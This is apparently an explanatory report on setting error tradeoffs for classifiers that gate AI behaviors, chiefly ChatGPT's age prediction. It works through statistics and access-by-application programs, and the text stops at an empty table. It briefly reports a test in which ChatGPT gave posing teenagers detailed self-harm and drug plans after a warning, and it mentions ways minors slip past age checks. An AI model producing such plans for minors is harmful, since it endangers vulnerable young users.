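# Setting error tradeoffs for classifiers that decide which AI model behaviors a user can unlock

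## What the classifier decides and how it can err

Some AI services use a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to estimate an attribute of the user and unlock or block certain model behaviors accordingly. The attribute is most often age, particularly whether the user is under 18. Because the estimate is uncertain, the service will wrongly unlock behaviors for some users and wrongly block them for others. The operator sets the error tradeoff by deciding in advance how many mistakes of each kind to accept.

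The *gate* is the rule that turns the classifier's output into access or no access. Users the gate treats as adults get the model's *full mode*, and those it treats as minors get a *restricted mode*. Distinguishing the classifier from the gate is useful because the same classifier can be used with a strict gate or a lax one.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI began rolling out a gate of this kind in ChatGPT in January 2026. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the classifier may draw on the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use the service, how they use it, and how long the account has existed. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the post that announced the rollout, also lists the user's stated age. These signs are all indirect, so a teacher who asks about homework every afternoon could look much like a student.

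A stated age counts for more when it is a teenager's than when it is an adult's. Under the arrangement in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a user who gives an age between 13 and 17 goes straight into restricted mode, which has been called "ChatGPT for Teens" since August 2026. A user who gives an adult's date of birth can still be placed there if the classifier predicts that they are under 18. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens* states that a verified age under 18 also puts a user in this mode.

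In restricted mode, the user keeps the account and can still study, write and ask questions. The model takes more care with graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and content that promotes extreme dieting or beauty standards. Since the August launch, OpenAI's rules for under-18s also tell the model not to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The user sees no ads and gets reminders to take breaks, as well as homework reminders that steer them towards step-by-step help. OpenAI's comparison sheet, *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, adds that the company's Atlas browser hides explicit search results by default. Users in restricted mode cannot switch off the main content safeguard. According to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, a linked parent may be able to, but the other teen protections can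 stay in place even then.

OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), published four months before the rollout, promised that ChatGPT would "default to the under-18 experience" whenever the company was not confident about someone's age or had incomplete information. Adults would then have ways to prove their age. The January post described the default more loosely as "a safer experience", and the current help page no longer contains the rule. OpenAI now writes that restricted mode comes on when ChatGPT predicts that an account "may belong to someone under 18", which could mean a 20% chance or a 60% chance. The 2025 rule clearly favored restricting people on weak evidence, but OpenAI did not specify in either post how weak that evidence could be.

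An adult in the wrong mode can appeal to a *second check*, a stronger and more burdensome test than the first classification. OpenAI uses an outside company, Persona, which asks for a live selfie, a government identity document, or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. After a user verifies, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. Adults can verify at any time if an updated prediction has moved them out of full mode, but the option is not always available for other accounts. This falls somewhat short of OpenAI's January promise that wrongly restricted users would "always" have a fast way back.

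The classification can also change as the account builds up a history, so someone who has used full mode for months may get an email saying that teen protections now apply. In the other direction, OpenAI is gradually introducing automatic transitions for users it identifies as 18 or older, with about a week's notice before the protections come off, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. A minor who gets that notice too early can verify their age to keep the protections, but a parent cannot do it for them. Correcting either mistake therefore depends largely on the user, and a 16-year-old who has just gained full mode has much less reason to complain than an adult stuck in restricted mode.

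### The two errors and the rates that measure them

The gate can mistake a minor for an adult (a *missed minor*) or an adult for a minor (a *restricted adult*). ChatGPT's system has made both errors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were placed in teen mode early in 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults.

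This example uses an invented service because OpenAI has not published enough figures in these posts and help pages to work through its own case. The service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100,000 belong to minors. The classifier gives every account a *score*, and the higher the score, the more likely the user is to be a minor. In each group, scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for adults and 2 for minors. The curves overlap, so some adults score higher than some minors, and no rule based on the score alone can sort everyone correctly.

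The gate compares each score with a *cutoff* and puts every account above it in restricted mode. Those accounts are *flagged*. Suppose the operator sets the cutoff at 1.0, halfway between the two means. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The cutoff is one standard deviation below the minors' mean, so the gate flags Φ(1) = 84.1% of minors. It is one standard deviation above the adults' mean, so the gate also flags 1 − Φ(1) = 15.9% of adults. In accounts, to the nearest hundred:

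| | Flagged (restricted mode) | Not flagged (full mode) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 84,100 | 15,900 missed minors | 100,000 |
| Adults | 142,800 restricted adults | 757,200 | 900,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of minors whom the gate flags, here 84.1%. The miss rate is one minus sensitivity, or 15.9%. *Specificity* is the share of adults whom the gate does not flag. It is also 84.1%, but only because the cutoff sits exactly midway between two curves of equal width. The false-alarm rate is one minus specificity, or 15.9%. The two error rates are equal, but the service has nine adults for every minor, so the gate restricts nine adults for every minor it misses.

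The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged users who are minors. The gate flags 226,900 accounts, of which 84,100 belong to minors, so the value is 37%. Most people in restricted mode are therefore adults, even though the classifier gets 84% of each group right. Sensitivity is the number of correctly flagged minors divided by all minors, whereas positive predictive value divides the same number by everyone flagged, which includes many adults because the adult population is so large. *Interrelationships Among Sensitivity, Precision, Accuracy, Specificity and Predictive Values in Bioassays* gives these formulas, which are standard in medical testing, along with the formula for accuracy, the share of all cases that a test gets right. Accuracy is a poor guide for a gate. In the example it is 84.1% at a cutoff of 1.0, but a gate that flagged nobody would reach 90% while missing every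 minor on the service.

In the rest of this report, a false positive is an adult who is wrongly restricted and a false negative is a minor who is missed. This follows medical usage, where a positive result means that the test found what it was looking for, in this case a minor. The technical literature also uses the terms the other way round. One example is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known public tests of software that estimates age from faces. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) defines a false positive as someone under the legal age whose estimate is at or above the "challenge age", the estimated age at which a person passes without further proof. A false negative is a person of legal age whose estimate falls below it. NIST's report cards on individual algorithms use the terms the same way.

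Some academic papers use the same convention. *Dorsal Hand Images for Immersive (XR) and Privacy-preserving Age Assurance* (2026), which tests age estimation from photographs of the back of the hand, counts minors whom the system accepts as false positives. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (2026), which uses an age threshold of 13, counts an underage user whom the system correctly catches as a true negative. This makes sense if "positive" means "passes the check". But a buyer who overlooks this definition could think a vendor's 2% false positive rate means that 2% of adults are wrongly flagged, when it means that 2% of minors get through.

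Raising the threshold can also have opposite effects, catching fewer minors when the classifier outputs a score that rises with the likelihood of being a minor, and more when it outputs an estimated age that is compared with a challenge age.

### Scores and probabilities

The scores in the example are not probabilities, and treating them as probabilities leads to mistakes. A score of 2.0 is the average for minors, and at that point the minors' curve is about 7.4 times as high as the adults' curve. But there are nine adults for every minor, so the probability that an account with this score belongs to a minor is 7.4 / (7.4 + 9), or about 45%, which makes it slightly more likely to belong to an adult.

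A classifier that reports probabilities is *calibrated* if they match what turns out to be true: among users to whom it gives a 20% probability of being minors, about 20% are minors. The hand-image study shows one way of getting from an age estimate to a probability. Its model produces a bell curve over the person's possible ages, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability that the person is an adult is the part of that curve above 18:

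P(adult) = 1 − Φ((18 − μ) / σ)

With an estimate of 21 and a standard deviation of 6 years, the probability that the person is an adult is 69%. The system lets the person through if the probability reaches a chosen threshold and otherwise sends them for age verification. The formula alone does not guarantee calibration. The 69% is right only if 69% of the people who get that output are adults, and checking this requires comparing the outputs with known ages.

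Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a classifier is useful to a gate. In the running example, 10% of accounts belong to minors, so a classifier that gave every account a 10% probability would be calibrated across the service as a whole, but it could not tell minors' accounts from adults'.

### Moving the cutoff

An operator who thinks 15,900 missed minors too many can lower the cutoff. The price is more restricted adults:

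| Cutoff | Sensitivity | Missed minors | False-alarm rate | Restricted adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 97.7% | 2,300 | 50.0% | 450,000 |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 6,700 | 30.9% | 277,700 |
| 1.0 | 84.1% | 15,900 | 15.9% | 142,800 |
| 1.5 | 69.1% | 30,900 | 6.7% | 60,100 |
| 2.0 | 50.0% | 50,000 | 2.3% | 20,500 |

As the gate gets stricter, it restricts more adults for each additional minor it catches. Going from 2.0 to 1.5 restricts about two more adults per additional minor, going from 1.0 to 0.5 restricts about 15, and going from 0.5 to 0.0 restricts about 39. The classifier itself does not determine whether any of these is an acceptable tradeoff.

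The receiver operating characteristic, or *ROC curve*, shows the same information in a single graph by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible cutoff. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the gate flags nobody, to the top right, where it flags everybody. In the running example, sensitivity at a false-alarm rate f is Φ(2 + Φ⁻¹(f)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. A classifier no better than chance would give a straight diagonal, and a good one gives a curve that bows towards the top left corner. Each row of the table is one point on the curve, and changing the cutoff only moves the gate to a different point on the same curve.

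People often summarize the curve by the area under it, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen minor scores higher than a randomly chosen adult. In the example, that is 92%. The area is useful for comparing classifiers, but it averages over cutoffs that no operator would choose and doesn't help an operator choose a cutoff.

Tests on real faces show the same tradeoff. In 2014, NIST found that catching 98% of people under 21 would have meant wrongly flagging 39% of those over 21. The software has improved since then, but the tradeoff remains. Hanaoka and colleagues tested an algorithm from the British company Yoti for a legal limit of 18. When they raised the challenge age from 22 to 31, the share of minors who got through fell from 6.9% to 0.3%, while the share of adults who faced a further check rose from 4.7% to 19.9%. Both shares are weighted averages. The adult average gives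 every age from 18 to 71 equal weight, so with a challenge age of 31, a service whose users are mostly in their twenties would ask far more than a fifth of its adults for proof.

The operator can reduce both errors at once only with a classifier that separates the groups better. Suppose new signals moved the minors' mean score in the example from 2 to 3 and changed nothing else. With the cutoff at 1.5, again halfway between the two groups' means, the gate would miss 6,700 minors and restrict 60,100 adults, less than half as many of each as before.

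Real products differ by that much. At a challenge age of 25, Neurotechnology's algorithm in the NIST test let through 22.0% of minors and held up 10.7% of adults. Yoti's did better on both counts with the same photographs, letting through 2.9% of minors and holding up 8.2% of adults. Yoti's algorithm is harder to compare with Incode's, which let through only 1.2% of minors but held up 12.0% of adults. Those figures alone aren't enough to tell whether Incode's is the better classifier or just has a stricter setting. Finding out requires comparing the two algorithms' curves at matched error rates.

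## Estimating how common the attribute is among users

Sensitivity and specificity describe a gate's accuracy on minors and on adults separately, so a vendor can measure both without knowing who uses a particular service. The chance that a flagged user is a minor also depends on the *base rate*, the share of minors among the users the service classifies. Operators have to find this number themselves, and it is often the hardest of the three to estimate.

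### From the base rate to the predictive value

Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence comes in, combines the three numbers. Call the base rate π. A user picked at random is a flagged minor with probability π × sensitivity, and a flagged adult with probability (1 − π) × (1 − specificity). The positive predictive value is the first of these as a share of the two together:

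PPV = π × sensitivity / [π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)]

At the running example's base rate of 10%, the formula gives 37%, the same as counting accounts did. Suppose a service for office workers uses the same classifier and cutoff, but only 2% of its accounts belong to minors. The value falls to 9.8%, so about nine out of ten people in restricted mode are there by mistake. The table shows the results at other base rates, again with 1,000,000 accounts and a cutoff of 1.0.

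| Base rate | Flagged minors | Flagged adults | Positive predictive value | Minors among users in full mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,400 | 157,100 | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 16,800 | 155,500 | 9.8% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 42,100 | 150,700 | 21.8% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 84,100 | 142,800 | 37.1% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 168,300 | 126,900 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The last column can make a gate look more effective than it is. On the office service, only 0.4% of users in full mode are minors, but without a gate the figure would be 2%.

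The same calculation is quicker in odds. The gate flags 84.1% of minors and 15.9% of adults, so a flag is 5.3 times as likely for a minor as for an adult. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that a user is a minor by 5.3. Starting odds of 1 to 9 become 5.3 to 9, a probability of 37%, and odds of 1 to 49 become 5.3 to 49, a probability of 9.8%. With this classifier and cutoff, most flagged users are minors only where the base rate is above about 16%.

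### The 12 million figure for ChatGPT

In March 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT had misclassified about 12% of minors. According to The Decoder's account of that report, about 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week. Multiplying the two figures gives about 12 million misclassified minors a week.

That product assumes, among other things, that the 12% error rate was typical. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that rate "at one point", so it may reflect a bad period or an early version. OpenAI's reply to the Journal, that its algorithm performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof, doesn't show whether 12% was typical. Engadget also describes the 100 million as teens, a group that includes 18- and 19-year-olds and leaves out children under 13.

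It also matters what the 12% is a percentage of. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*, put it as "some 12% of the time", which much more plausibly means 12% of minors than 12% of all the classifier's decisions. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users when age prediction launched in January, according to ARY News' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT*, so 100 million minors would be about 12.5% of the total. To miss minors in 12% of all its decisions, the classifier would have had to miss nearly every one of them. The figure could still cover either all minors or only those who had not already given a teenager's age. If half of the 100 million had given their real age and the 12% applied to the other half, the classifier would have missed 6 million.

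None of these accounts gives the false-alarm rate that went with the 12% miss rate, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the classifier was good. A gate that put a random 88% of all users in restricted mode would also miss 12% of minors. The classifier in the running example would have the same miss rate if the operator moved its cutoff to 0.83, but it would restrict 20.5% of adults. The improved version, with the minors' mean at 3, could reach that miss rate while restricting only 3.4% of adults. Among 700 million adults, the original version would mistakenly restrict about 143 million and the improved version about 24 million.

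The Journal's numbers drew attention because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" that would have let ChatGPT write erotica for adults. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced the plan on X in October 2025, and in December another executive, Fidji Simo, said to expect the feature in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI's advisory board on wellbeing and AI unanimously opposed the plan in January, partly because its members thought minors would get around the protections. OpenAI postponed the launch in early March but insisted the feature was still coming. Later that month it put the plan on hold indefinitely after pushback from staff, investors and advisors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). It wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before making any product decision,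 according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date and the existing limits on erotic content remained, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica.

The fear that this feature would give millions of teenagers access to an erotic chatbot did not come true. However, a minor whom ChatGPT misclassifies as an adult still goes without the teen protections.

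### Which users belong in the base rate

The base rate should usually be the share of minors among users whose access depends on the classifier, not among all users. OpenAI already restricts anyone who gives a teenager's age, so age prediction makes a difference only for the rest. If 60,000 of the 100,000 minors in the running example give their real age, the classifier has to find 40,000 minors among the remaining 940,000 accounts. The base rate is then 4.3%, and only 19% of the users it flags are minors.

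The remaining minors may also be harder to detect. All of them have given an adult's date of birth (or none), so their stated age doesn't help distinguish them from adults. Some may use the service in more adult ways than the teenagers who answered honestly. A sensitivity measured on all minors could therefore be too high for this group. If sensitivity were 70% instead of 84.1%, and the gate still flagged the same number of adults, the positive predictive value would fall further, to 16%.

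The same gate can have two correct miss rates, depending on whether declared minors are counted. In this version of the example, the classifier misses about 6,300 minors, or 15.9% of the 40,000 it has to find. That is 6.3% of all the minors on the service, because the other 60,000 declared their age and didn't depend on the classifier. Companies have an incentive to quote the lower rate, so anyone comparing two services should check that both count declared minors the same way.

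Adults who verify their age leave the pool, which slightly raises the share of minors among the remaining users. The operator therefore has to re-estimate that share from time to time.

The gate acts on accounts rather than people. A family may share one account, and a teenager may have several, so a survey of people gives only an approximate base rate for accounts.

### Surveys, birth dates and verified ages

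Surveys are the easiest source for an outsider to obtain. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, surveyed 1,458 American teenagers between September 25 and October 9, 2025. According to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*, Pew weighted the sample to represent 13- to 17-year-olds who live with their parents. It found that 64% used AI chatbots and 28% used them daily. Pew's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* reports that in a February 2026 survey, 51% of adults did not use chatbots and 24% used them daily.

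The operator needs the share of chatbot users who are teenagers, but Pew reports the shares of teenagers and adults who use chatbots. Bayes' theorem converts one to the other using the sizes of the two populations. The United States has roughly 12 adults for every person aged 13 to 17. For each such group of 13 people, Pew's figures imply 0.64 teenage users and 12 × 0.49 = 5.88 adult users, so teenagers are about 10% of users. The same calculation for daily use gives 9%. Dividing the Journal's 100 million minors by 800 million weekly users gave 12.5% for ChatGPT worldwide, which is fairly close given how different the methods are.

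I would not read much precision into that agreement.

The surveys leave out children under 13 and teenagers who do not live with their parents, and some teenagers will not tell pollsters everything. The surveys of teenagers and adults also have to use matching questions. If one counts teenagers who have ever tried a chatbot and the other counts adults who currently use one, the result will overstate the teenage share.

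Daily chatbot use also varies with age among adults. In Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily*, it is 31% among people aged 18 to 29, 34% among those aged 30 to 49, and 7% among those 65 and older. Teenagers, at 28%, are therefore no more likely to use chatbots daily than young adults. The age difference matters for specificity because a chatbot's adult users are younger than adults in general, and a classifier is most likely to confuse younger adults with minors.

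Stated birth dates cover far more of a service's own users than any survey, and they cost almost nothing to collect. They tend to undercount minors, who have a reason to claim to be 18, and adults have little reason to offset this by claiming to be 15. The number of declared minors is therefore a reasonable minimum for the service as a whole, but it provides very little information about the minors who gave a false date, who matter most for the classifier.

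Identity documents give the most accurate age for each person, but the people who verify are not a random sample, since many are adults appealing a flag. An operator could instead ask a random sample of users to verify their ages and follow up with those who refuse. This would give better evidence than the other methods, but it would bother people who have done nothing to prompt the request.

### Differences between products, countries and seasons

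A base rate from one product may be badly wrong for another. Ben's Bites' *A survey of 1,458 US teens* lists Pew's results by product: 59% of teenagers said they used ChatGPT, 23% Gemini, 20% Meta AI, 14% Copilot and 9% Character.ai, a service for chatting with invented characters. The share of a product's users who are minors also depends on how many adults use it, so that share could be higher for Character.ai than for ChatGPT. If a service reached 9% of American teenagers but only 1% of American adults, teenagers would make up 43% of those users. With the running example's classifier and cutoff, 80% of the flags would then be correct.

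Countries differ in how many teenagers they have and in how many people use chatbots. If Pew's usage rates held in a country with six adults per teenager instead of 12, teenagers would be 18% of users and the positive predictive value would be 54%. If a company applies one cutoff worldwide, the users it restricts will therefore be more likely to be teenagers in some countries than in others, even if the classifier works equally well everywhere.

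The share of users who are minors probably also varies with the school year. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), more than half of teenagers said they had used chatbots to find information and to do schoolwork, while 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Pew surveyed them during term time, so its figures may be too high for July. If half of the minors in the running example stopped using the service over the summer and the adults stayed, the base rate among active accounts would drop from 10% to 5.3%, and the share of flags that are correct would drop from 37% to 23%.

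Summer could also change the classifier's error rates, because a 15-year-old on holiday asks fewer homework questions and can be online on weekday mornings. If flags drop in July, the operator can't tell from that alone whether fewer minors are using the service or the classifier is missing more of them.

### Working back from the flagged share

Operators always know what share of accounts their gate flags, and it is tempting to take this as the share of minors. In the running example that would be 22.7%, more than twice the true figure. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test, removes the expected errors. The flagged share is made up of flagged minors and flagged adults:

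flagged share = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the base rate gives:

π = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a flagged share of 22.7% and both rates at 84.1%, this is 0.068 / 0.682, or 10%, which is correct.

The estimate depends heavily on specificity. If the true specificity were 81%, the same flagged share would imply that only 5.7% of users were minors. At 87% it would imply 13.6%, and at 77% the formula gives a negative number of minors, so one of the inputs must be wrong. Sensitivity matters much less. Lowering it from 84.1% to 81% moves the estimate only from 10% to 10.4%. Because adults are 90% of the accounts, a one-point error in specificity changes the expected number of flags by nearly 1% of all accounts, while the same error in sensitivity changes it by about 0.1%.

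More traffic would do little to narrow the estimate, because with a million accounts the flagged share already has almost no sampling error. The uncertainty comes from the test that measured specificity. If the operator ran that test on 1,000 adults of known age, the margin of error on specificity would be about 2.3 percentage points, and the estimated base rate could be anywhere from 7% to 13%. Getting the base rate to within half a point would take about 36,000 such adults, and they would have to resemble the adults on the service. A sample with too many 40-year-olds would make specificity look too high, which would inflate the estimated share of minors.

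The correction is more dependable for tracking changes. If the error rates hold steady, the change in the base rate equals the change in the flagged share divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). A rise in the flagged share from 22.7% to 24.1% of accounts then means the share of minors rose by about 2.1 percentage points if specificity is 84.1%, or about 2.2 if it is 81%. An operator who is unsure whether the base rate is 6% or 10% can still have some confidence that it rose by about two points. This does not hold if something like the summer holidays changes the error rates at the same time.

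For setting up a gate, a range of estimates reflects the uncertainty about how common the attribute is more honestly than a single number. The operator can compare the estimates from declared birth dates, surveys and the corrected flagged share, then work out the consequences of the lowest and highest. The range also affects the choice of cutoff, which should be higher when the attribute is rarer.

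### Rare attributes and access by application

Being under 18 is common, but some gates are meant to detect much rarer attributes, such as the intent to use a model's cybersecurity or biology capabilities to do harm. Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 has this intent and that a classifier detects it with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, far better than the age classifier in the running example. Among 1,000,000 users, there are 100 would-be misusers, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 users, or 9,999 people. Fewer than 1% of the flagged users are would-be misusers, and the gate restricts about 111 people who meant no harm for each misuser it correctly flags.

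For half of the flags to be right, specificity would have to be about 99.991%. That would be difficult to measure, because an operator would need tens of thousands of users known to be harmless to see even a handful of false alarms. A classifier also has less evidence of bad intent than of age, since a security engineer testing a company's network and a criminal breaking into it may type the same request.

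Actual flag rates suggest how large the problem could be. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has safeguards that reroute some requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to a less capable model. According to the technology site VKTR, they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. If the rate were close to 5% and 1 session in 10,000 were malicious, at most 1 in 500 flagged sessions would be malicious. That would be a very poor basis for banning users, but the errors matter less here because the safeguards look for sensitive requests rather than malicious people, and the user still gets an answer from the other model.

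The alternative is to keep the riskiest behaviors locked for everyone and ask the people who need them to apply. Suppose that 4,900 security professionals in the example apply, along with all 100 would-be misusers. The base rate among applicants would be 2%, 200 times the rate among users in general. A review with the same error rates as the classifier would turn away 90 misusers and 49 professionals, so about 65% of its refusals would be correct. The other 995,000 users would not need to be judged.

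Reviewers should also have better evidence than a classifier. They can look for proof of legitimate work, which honest applicants can usually supply, instead of trying to infer intent from conversations.

Anthropic uses this arrangement for its strongest current model. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through one of two verification programs.

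The help page for one of them, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, shows how much proof the company wants for each level of access:

| Tier | Who can apply | Main evidence | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Identity or business verification and a description of the security work | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organizations only, up to 75 users | Also proof of offensive security work, such as accreditation, staff certifications or a redacted test report | Two weeks, currently longer |
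| Specialized Access | Organizations only, up to 25 users | Also authorization to test critical systems, reviewed with the US government | None set |

An independent researcher can get Mythos at the lowest tier with a government identity document and perhaps a live selfie. Applicants must also attest to security controls such as multi-factor authentication, which make approved accounts harder to steal. Applicants whom Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days. Anthropic warns that approved users may still encounter false positives, where the classifiers block work that their tier allows.

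OpenAI began a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes the program's expansion in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Individuals can complete an automated identity check to face less friction from the ordinary safeguards, and those who provide further proof that they are defenders can request a model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it preferred objective criteria to manual decisions. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that the company's newest model of this kind, GPT-6 Cyber, went first to a small number of approved customers.

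Someone with a legitimate need but no employer, certificate or public record may find it hard to qualify through an application, and a determined attacker has more reason than most people to apply with false documents. In the example, 10 of the 100 misusers get through the review, as many as the classifier would have missed. This is one reason to keep monitoring approved accounts, and Anthropic generally requires members of its program to let it retain their data.

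Requiring users to apply for access works best when few honest users need what is locked. Few need tools for breaking into computer systems, but nine out of ten users in the running example are entitled to a chatbot's full mode. If they all had to apply, the ages of 900,000 adults would have to be checked to keep out 100,000 minors, whereas the classifier at a cutoff of 1.0 inconveniences 142,800 adults.

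## Weighing a missed minor against a restricted adult

An operator can use the base rate and the classifier's error rates to predict how many minors a gate will miss and how many adults it will restrict. To choose a cutoff, the operator also needs a *cost ratio*, the number of restricted adults it considers as bad as one missed minor. Correct decisions have downsides too, so the operator has four outcomes to weigh.

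### What each outcome costs

| Outcome | Cost to the user | Cost to others |
|---|---|---|
| Minor in full mode (missed minor) | Possible exposure to sexual content or self-harm material; emotional dependence | Distress for the family; lawsuits against the operator |
| Adult in restricted mode (restricted adult) | Lost information and functions, or the effort and privacy risk of verifying | Lost subscriptions for the operator |
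| Minor in restricted mode | Lost useful answers, plus any harm that still gets through | Parents may supervise less if they overrate the protections |
| Adult in full mode | Analysis of their behavior to guess their age; harm to vulnerable adults | Little that the gate could prevent |

Most of the evidence about missed minors comes from simulated conversations and lawsuits, which can show what might happen to a minor in full mode but not how often it happens. In August 2025, before ChatGPT had age prediction or a teen mode, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, classed more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT responses as dangerous. Researchers posing as vulnerable teenagers typically got a warning followed by a detailed plan for drug use, a calorie-restricted diet or self-injury, according to an Associated Press story published by PBS.

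Sexual content and emotional dependence can occur together. KPUG reported that a Florida mother sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbot drew her 14-year-old son into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his suicide. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* cites a 2025 survey in which 33% of teenagers who used AI companions had at least once chosen one over a person for an important or serious conversation. Those teenagers may have been dependent on the AI, or they may have had nobody else to ask. The figure is not specific to ChatGPT.

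The harm from missing a minor also depends on the minor's age. KPUG's story mentions research in which 13- and 14-year-olds were significantly more likely than older teenagers to trust a chatbot's advice. If most of the minors a classifier misses are 17, its misses probably do less harm than the same number spread evenly across minors of all ages.

The public evidence on restricted adults is mostly complaints. After the January 2026 rollout, some of the adults TechRadar quoted objected to verifying their age as much as to the restrictions. One Reddit user threatened to cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. The article doesn't count such users, so they could be 1% of restricted adults or half of them. Complaints also leave out adults who never notice which mode they are in.

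The worry about identity checks has some basis. In 2025, a breach at a company that handled customer service for the chat platform Discord may have exposed about 70,000 users' government-ID photos. Discord told The Record that the vendor had used the photos to review age-related appeals. A wrongly restricted adult might have to submit an ID photo to ChatGPT's checker for the same purpose.

A much larger breach came to light in September 2026, when criminals offered scans of about 153 million American and Canadian driver's licenses for sale. A journalist traced the scans to the verification company IDScan. *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the company had confirmed a hack. IDScan's customers include cannabis retailers, gun stores and banks, so many of these people probably showed their licenses for reasons other than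 using a website or chatbot.

Quick deletion protects better against a one-time theft than against continuous access. If half of the 142,800 restricted adults in the running example each submitted a document over a year, the checker would receive 71,400 documents. If it deleted each one after seven days, a thief who copied the files once would get about 1,400 of them. A thief with continuous access for the whole year could take them all. According to Techdirt's *Hackers Had A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned* (2026), IDScan's intruders had such access for more than a year.

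Minors also lose some legitimate uses when the gate correctly restricts them. Altman (2025), in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, wrote that ChatGPT should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide, but should not discuss suicide with a teenager even in creative writing. This rule may protect a teenager who uses fiction to get instructions, but it also turns away a 17-year-old who wants to write about a friend's suicide.

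The operator has costs of its own. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) says Oregon sued OpenAI in November 2026 for allegedly endangering children and misleading parents. Lost subscriptions, on the other hand, are a reason to restrict fewer adults. It is better to keep these costs separate from the harm to users, because otherwise a court settlement could change the relative weight of the two errors when nothing has changed for minors or adults.

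### The benefit of flagging a minor

The value of catching a minor depends on what restricted mode does for them:

benefit of flagging a minor = harm in full mode × share of it that restricted mode prevents − useful access lost

The cost ratio is the net benefit of restricting one minor divided by the harm of restricting one adult. For example, suppose restricting one adult does 1 unit of harm, and full mode would do an average of 30 units of harm per minor, counting the many who would come to no harm. If restricted mode prevents 80% of that harm but deprives each minor of useful access worth 4 units, the net benefit is 30 × 0.8 − 4 = 20 units per minor. Missing one minor is then as bad as restricting 20 adults.

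If restricted mode prevents only 40% of the harm, half as much as before, the benefit drops to 8. The benefit falls by more than half because the minor still loses the same useful access. If restricted mode prevents less than about 13% of the harm, flagging a minor does more harm than good.

In the running example, moving the cutoff from 1.0 to 0.5 restricts about 15 more adults for each additional minor caught. That is worth doing if missing one minor is as bad as restricting 20 adults, but not if it is only as bad as restricting 8. The change affects about 135,000 adults. If the restricted mode protects minors less well, that is usually a reason to restrict fewer adults, even though it is natural to want to apply a failing safeguard more widely.

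The ratio may not fall, however, if restricted mode works badly because it barely differs from full mode, since adults then lose little by being in it. It falls most when restricted mode blocks what adults want but still lets through much of what hurts minors.

### What testers found in ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, published a test of ChatGPT's restricted mode in October 2026. The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the group's testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before ChatGPT for Teens launched in August and half after. Most of their accounts had stated ages from 13 to 17.

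Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance which of 390 mental-health prompts warranted a crisis resource, and they chose 201. The testers then ran the same prompts on 13-year-olds' accounts before and after the launch:

| Response to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
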